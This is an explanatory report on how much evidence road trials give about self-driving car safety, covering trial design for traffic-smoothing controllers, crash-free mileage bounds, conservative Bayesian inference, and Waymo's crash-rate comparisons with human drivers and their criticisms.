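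Suppose the mornings of the test varied as much. For the difference in average speed between the three mornings with the learned controller and the other two, the half-width of the 95 per cent interval would be

3.18 × 5.1 × √(1/3 + 1/2) ≈ 15 miles per hour

where 3.18 is the multiplier for so few days. That is nearly half the average speed. No number of extra cars would narrow it, though a larger fleet might have a larger effect.

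Ranking the days by smoothness would not settle the question either. Even if the three controlled mornings had been the smoothest of the five, a random choice would have picked them one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose three mornings from five. The consortium also did not choose at random, since it put all the controlled mornings at the end of the week.

Jang and colleagues compare whole days in some of their analyses, despite their own warning. Speeds on Tuesday fell into two clusters, around 10 and 30 metres per second, which they interpret as the slow and fast parts of waves. The clusters were less distinct on Friday, but Tuesday had bad weather, and Friday may simply be an easier day, as it was in the list of six. They also describe Friday's variance as smaller than Tuesday's in the text, but its standard deviation as higher in the caption under the Friday chart.

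If fuel use per mile varies between days by 16 per cent, like speed, detecting a saving of 10 per cent would take

2 × 7.85 × (0.16 / 0.10)² ≈ 40

mornings with control and 40 without, or 16 weeks of weekdays.

### Switching control on and off by schedule

A team could learn more from a shorter trial by choosing at random when to switch the controllers on. In the simplest version, the fleet drives every morning, so that the extra cars are always in the traffic, and the team tosses a coin each day to decide whether to activate the learned controller.

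Monday, the "off" condition, was not a neutral baseline, because ordinary adaptive cruise control makes traffic waves worse, according to Ameli and colleagues. A learned controller that did better might still worsen the waves, only by less. A useful trial would also include mornings when people control the speed themselves.

Switching the control on and off within a morning could save many days. The team could fit four half-hour blocks between 7 and 9 a.m., two with control and two without, in random order. At 20 miles per hour a car needs about 13 minutes to cross the stretch covered by the cameras, so the team would discard the first 15 minutes of each block. Rain that lasts all morning would then affect both conditions. The difference between the two conditions would vary less from day to day than the raw averages do, though five mornings would still yield only five differences. The main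 weakness is that a jam from one block may last well into the next, which did not happen on the small ring.

The traffic in the opposite direction cannot serve as a baseline, because the morning congestion on this stretch is only inbound.

Later studies on the same road cover far more days but address different questions. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday mornings from 2024 and more than 500,000 reconstructed vehicle paths to estimate the emissions that smoothing could save. It had no controlled fleet, so it does not measure the effect of real cars. It leaves out holidays and days with major disruptions such as several closed lanes. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the cameras to study how drivers respond to speed-limit signs set by a learned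 system. Signs are easier to run for months than a fleet that needs 170 drivers.

### Eighteen months with one passenger van

The single van in the Iowa passenger trial described earlier covered about 3,800 miles in its counted drives. The Nashville fleet drove six times as far in one week, but only on one motorway in November, whereas the van drove on winter, harvest and summer roads.

The duration of the van's trial was more informative than the distance it covered. Safety drivers took over about equally often in the phases that ended in July and October 2022. A trial confined to either phase would have given about the same rate, but wouldn't have shown whether it was stable. The rate can change over time, as it did for the automated mail van in San Diego, which needed more interventions once students returned.

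A single short run can also easily miss faults that build up while a system operates, like the overflowing recording buffer in Iowa. In Nashville, the server slowed down on the fourth day because its calculations had grown rapidly more demanding. The team solved this by running the calculations periodically and storing the results.

The length of the trial also made it hard to separate the effects of new software from those of the season. A team can separate them by keeping one old version unchanged and pairing its drives with those of the new version in every phase. If the old version also performs better in October, the conditions have become easier. This method requires extra drives, and it stops working once the old software no longer runs on the van's updated hardware.

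Nice and colleagues name the short duration of the Nashville test as a limitation and want to run such fleets for months or years. Their system was not ready for that because the cars uploaded their recordings over Wi-Fi in the headquarters car park, and the software assumed a regular connection. In a long deployment the cars would be away from the researchers for long periods, so they would also need better protection against tampering and a way to avoid recording sensitive data about their drivers.

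## Crash records and how far small trials fall short of a safety claim

None of the trials described so far covered enough distance to measure a crash rate. Average human drivers would have had about 0.06 injury crashes over the distance the Nashville fleet drove in a week. A team can calculate how much a crash-free trial shows about safety, but it is usually very little. Nearly all the evidence that self-driving cars crash less often than people comes from one company, Waymo, whose cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

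### What a crash-free trial rules out

The reasoning is the same as for 200 km without a takeover. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate of λ per mile, the probability of having none in n miles is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n

Suppose two cars drive a combined 1,000 miles without an injury crash. The upper limit on their injury crash rate is then 3 per 1,000 miles, or 3,000 per million. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) puts the human rate in the three cities where Waymo then operated at 2.80 per million miles. The trial therefore rules out only rates more than a thousand times the human one. Average human drivers would complete 1,000 miles without an injury crash 99.7 per cent of the time, and a system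 with a hundred times their crash rate would do so 76 per cent of the time.

The table shows how many event-free miles bring the limit down to the human rate. The first two rates come from Kusano and colleagues, the third from Waymo's public safety page, and the death rate from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation analysis by Kalra and Paddock.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Time for two cars, each driving 100 miles a day |
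|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.68 | 640,000 | 9 years |
| Injury crash | 2.80 | 1.07 million | 15 years |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 195 years |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 3,800 years |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, assuming nobody dies. One death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7 and the required distance to 435 million miles, and two deaths raise them to 6.3 and 578 million.

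Measuring the death rate takes many more miles than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20 per cent requires observing (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. If a fleet were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, proving it would take about 5 billion miles, over which about 43 people would die. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies cannot establish safety against deaths by test-driving before release, although a few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes in general.

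Small trials also nearly always have a safety driver, so their crash-free miles are evidence about the system and the driver together.

### Starting from prior evidence

The 3/n limit doesn't account for anything known about a system before its first mile. By then a team has usually run simulations and track tests, and Bayesian statistics can take these into account. The assessor starts with a probability that the system is safe enough and updates it as the miles accumulate. The standard version requires a starting probability for every possible crash rate, and with few or no crashes, these assumptions largely determine the answer.

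Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the death rate is at or below some goal ε. Out of all the sets of probabilities that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If no deaths have occurred, that means placing all the confidence exactly at the goal and all the doubt at the rate p that the assessor wants to rule out. After n death-free miles, the odds that the system meets the goal are

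θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n)

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that a system meets the goal of ε has odds of 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1. A system that meets the goal would have a 99 per cent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while one as deadly as human drivers would have a 47 per cent chance. Driving that far without a death therefore multiplies the odds by 99/47, or about 2.1, which raises them from 9 to about 19. This assessor needs 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million, but one who starts only 10 per cent confident needs 476 million.

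Under this method, a small trial adds little confidence. If earlier evidence again gives a starting confidence of 90 per cent, and the goal is an injury-crash rate one-hundredth of the human rate, 1,000 crash-free miles raise that confidence only to 90.02 per cent.

The conclusion therefore depends on the quality of the earlier evidence. Being 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is a bold claim, and a simulator that is easier than real roads could wrongly support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence on a simple backup system, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it more thoroughly than a learned driving model. They also mention the record of similar systems and failure-free simulation as possible evidence. Even if the prior confidence is correct, no amount of driving can then support a claim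 that the car is safer than the goal.

The calculation also assumes that the crash rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may depend on one another. A constant crash rate is harder to defend, because companies keep updating their software and moving into new cities. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the earlier miles count in full. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the car needs about 19 million more death-free miles in the new city. At 80 per cent it needs 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The same figures apply to a new software version.

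*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also finds that old evidence has a limited effect. In its example, the car has passed 200 test scenarios in the new setting without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 per cent, where it levels off.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that even conservative assumptions can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions when the records lack detail. The paper considers a monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. If the log gives only the number of failures, four failures could mean four needless stops or four missed dangers.

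Crashes greatly increase the mileage needed to support a safety claim. With 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 79 billion miles to support a claim for which RAND's approach requires 5 billion. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed many proposals for shortening road tests and found that none could fully replace road testing.

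### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities. Its researchers count the crashes that the company has to report to the federal road safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. They divide that count by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places.

Kusano and colleagues analysed 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. The cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85 per cent below the human benchmark of 2.80. That rate is based on only about three crashes, so its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 1.23 per million miles. The whole interval is below the benchmark, so the evidence for fewer injury crashes was already strong, but the size of the reduction was uncertain. The rate of police-reported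 crashes was 55 per cent below the human benchmark. For crashes with any damage, the results varied with the choice of benchmark.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025, enough to divide the crashes into 11 types. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 per cent below the human benchmark, with an interval of 87 to 99 per cent. Rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and no crash type had a significantly higher rate.

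Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent below the benchmark of 3.77. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance. The Poisson intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts, with the expected numbers taken as exact.

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
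|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36 to 58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90 to over 99% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The pedestrian result shows why distance matters. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had one pedestrian crash of the kind people would report to the police, which was 0.24 times the human rate. The interval ran from 0.03 to 1.69, so the cars could have been much better than human drivers or considerably worse. Seven injury crashes over five times that distance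 are enough to show a large reduction.

Waymo's cars improved least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, probably because another driver usually causes them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than into human-driven ones, but the interval for that reduction includes zero.

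### Matching the human benchmark

The human benchmark depends on where, when and how people drive. Waymo uses police records and traffic counts from the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out motorways because its comparison only includes driverless miles on other roads. It also weights each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 in the centre. If residents drive 80 per cent of their miles in the suburbs, their average is 2.8. The benchmark for a taxi fleet that drives half its miles in each area should be 4. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles would look worse than the city average, although it is safer than people driving the same mix of streets.

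Time of day is harder to match because public traffic counts are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) combined crash records from four counties with hourly traffic data from a commercial supplier. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Taxis are busy at those hours. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), people drive only 1.5 per cent of their miles overnight, and Waymo's cars drive four times that share.

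Human drivers who covered the same places at the same times as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with human drivers matched in this stricter way, Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (interval 77 to 88 per cent) and 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (interval 78 to 100 per cent). The safety page, which adjusts for place but not time, also shows 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, so the result does not seem to depend much on when the cars drive.

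A fair comparison also has to count the same thing for human drivers and self-driving fleets. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that is exactly as safe as human drivers look about 75 per cent worse.

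### Criticisms and replies

The main studies are by employees of Waymo, which has an interest in the result. Waymo replies that it publishes its mileage and list of crashes so that others can repeat the calculations, and that journals reviewed the earlier papers. The IIHS study is more reassuring. It found 64 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

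The IIHS researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage and on descriptions that companies had written, and often partly redacted, for much of the crash information. These descriptions can affect the result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026; not the Jang of the Nashville trial) used a language model to analyse the companies' accounts of crashes. The forms also recorded which parts of the vehicles had touched, and these entries showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Injuries and airbag deployments have their own fields on the form, so data on them depend less on the wording of the descriptions.

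Police records undercount crashes by human drivers, because Americans do not report about 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage or about 32 per cent of crashes with injuries. Kusano and colleagues corrected for this by raising human drivers' recorded injury rate from 1.92 to 2.80 per million miles. The correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city. Without it, Waymo's rate in that study would still have been 79 per cent lower than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by counting only the company crashes that they judged a person would have reported, 159 of 736.

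| Study | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 7.14 million | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo's safety page | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The highest human benchmark is two and a half times the lowest, yet the reductions are similar, partly because a study with a stricter definition of a crash applies it to both human drivers and self-driving cars. Results for individual cities are less consistent. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the correction for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while the IIHS figure covers the wider urban area. The reduction in injury crashes there is 90 per cent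 by Waymo's method and 76 per cent by the IIHS method. For all police-reportable crashes, the IIHS found a reduction of only 35 per cent there, which Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests may reflect inconsistent reporting to the police.

A crash is less likely to injure someone if the car is empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment, a measure that does not depend on passengers, also fell by 82 per cent.

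Some critics consider the average human driver too easy a comparison, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues accept the average as a useful baseline but warn that beating it does not make a system "safe". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* argues that Waymo's cars should be compared with newer cars, which have better driver aids. Waymo's page cites a study that does this, using insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re together with Waymo. Injury claims were 90 per cent lower and property damage claims 86 per cent lower than for cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

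Deaths are still too rare to judge, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, Waymo's fleet would be just short of the 275 million miles needed. The distance needed also depends on the city. Waymo's researchers found that drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often as drivers in Boston. In a city with a third of the national death rate, a fleet needs about 825 million death-free miles.

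Waymo points to crashes with serious injuries or deaths as the best available substitute. Its cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations test the system on crashes that people have, so they cannot reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

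The results also apply only to the places and conditions the cars drive in. In the first study, Waymo's cars stayed on roads with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour and did not drive in thick fog or heavy rain. None of the cities has much snow. Restricting the benchmark to the same counties and roads makes the comparison fair there, but does not show how the cars would perform elsewhere. The mileage also combines many software versions because, Waymo says, splitting it up would leave too few crashes in each part. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

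The results also do not apply to other companies. Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS study that people might have reported to the police, but it did not publish enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates may come from an unusually safe operator.

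### Comparing crashes without mileage

A case-control study does not need mileage data because it compares the circumstances of crashes. According to Jang's summary, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California, matched by the conditions in which they happened. In most scenarios, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash than human drivers, but they were 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

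These ratios are easy to misread as crash rates. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 automated crashes happen at dusk, and 200 out of 10,000 human-driven crashes do. The odds of a crash being at dusk are 100 to 900 for the automated vehicles and 200 to 9,800 for people, so the odds ratio is 5.4. But if the automated vehicles crash a fifth as often per mile overall, and both groups drive the same share of their miles at dusk, the two groups have the same number of dusk crashes per mile. The finding is still useful to a trial team because it suggests that a system's advantage may shrink or disappear in poor light. Scanlon and colleagues found fewer crashes in every period they examined, but their four-hour periods, such as midnight to 4 a.m., do not isolate dusk.

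The result for turning seems to conflict with Waymo's 96 per cent reduction at intersections and with Jang's own analysis of federal reports from several companies. In that analysis, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. But Abdel-Aty and Ding included vehicles with driver assistance, where a person is still responsible, and grouped different kinds of turn together. Jang considers the two results not directly comparable. The mix of crash types also cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often.

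### When practitioners decide that testing is enough

The nine testing experts Song and colleagues interviewed described several ways of deciding when to stop testing. One compares results with requirements the team set before testing began. Two use performance and coverage measures to decide whether a stage needs more testing. Two said that engineers rely partly on experience when the stopping point is unclear. Time and budget also affect how much a team tests.

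Two experts described a saturation rule for testing the whole system: a team moves on once it has collected enough driving data and the car keeps behaving as expected. One of them releases systems in phases, each with its own mileage target. The rule works well for common problems, which recur, but provides little evidence about rare ones. Even 10,000 consistent, crash-free miles are still compatible with 300 injury crashes per million miles, about a hundred times the human benchmark.

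Phased release can limit harm while evidence accumulates. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which a company first deploys on a small scale and uses conservative Bayesian inference to estimate the chance of completing the next stretch of driving without a failure. Each stretch completed safely adds evidence to support a longer one.

Another expert said that certification tests set a minimum, while statistics on human driving set a higher standard for systems already in service. The expert also noted that companies rarely publish comparable results, so a team often cannot tell how its system ranks against others. One company organises its evidence as a safety case, but this does not settle how safe the system must be.

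Waymo approves each software version before release, using its own tests and a safety case, and then uses crash statistics to check that judgement. Kusano and colleagues write that crash records cannot justify a release in advance, and that a crash rate below that of human drivers does not by itself show that a system is free of unreasonable risk.
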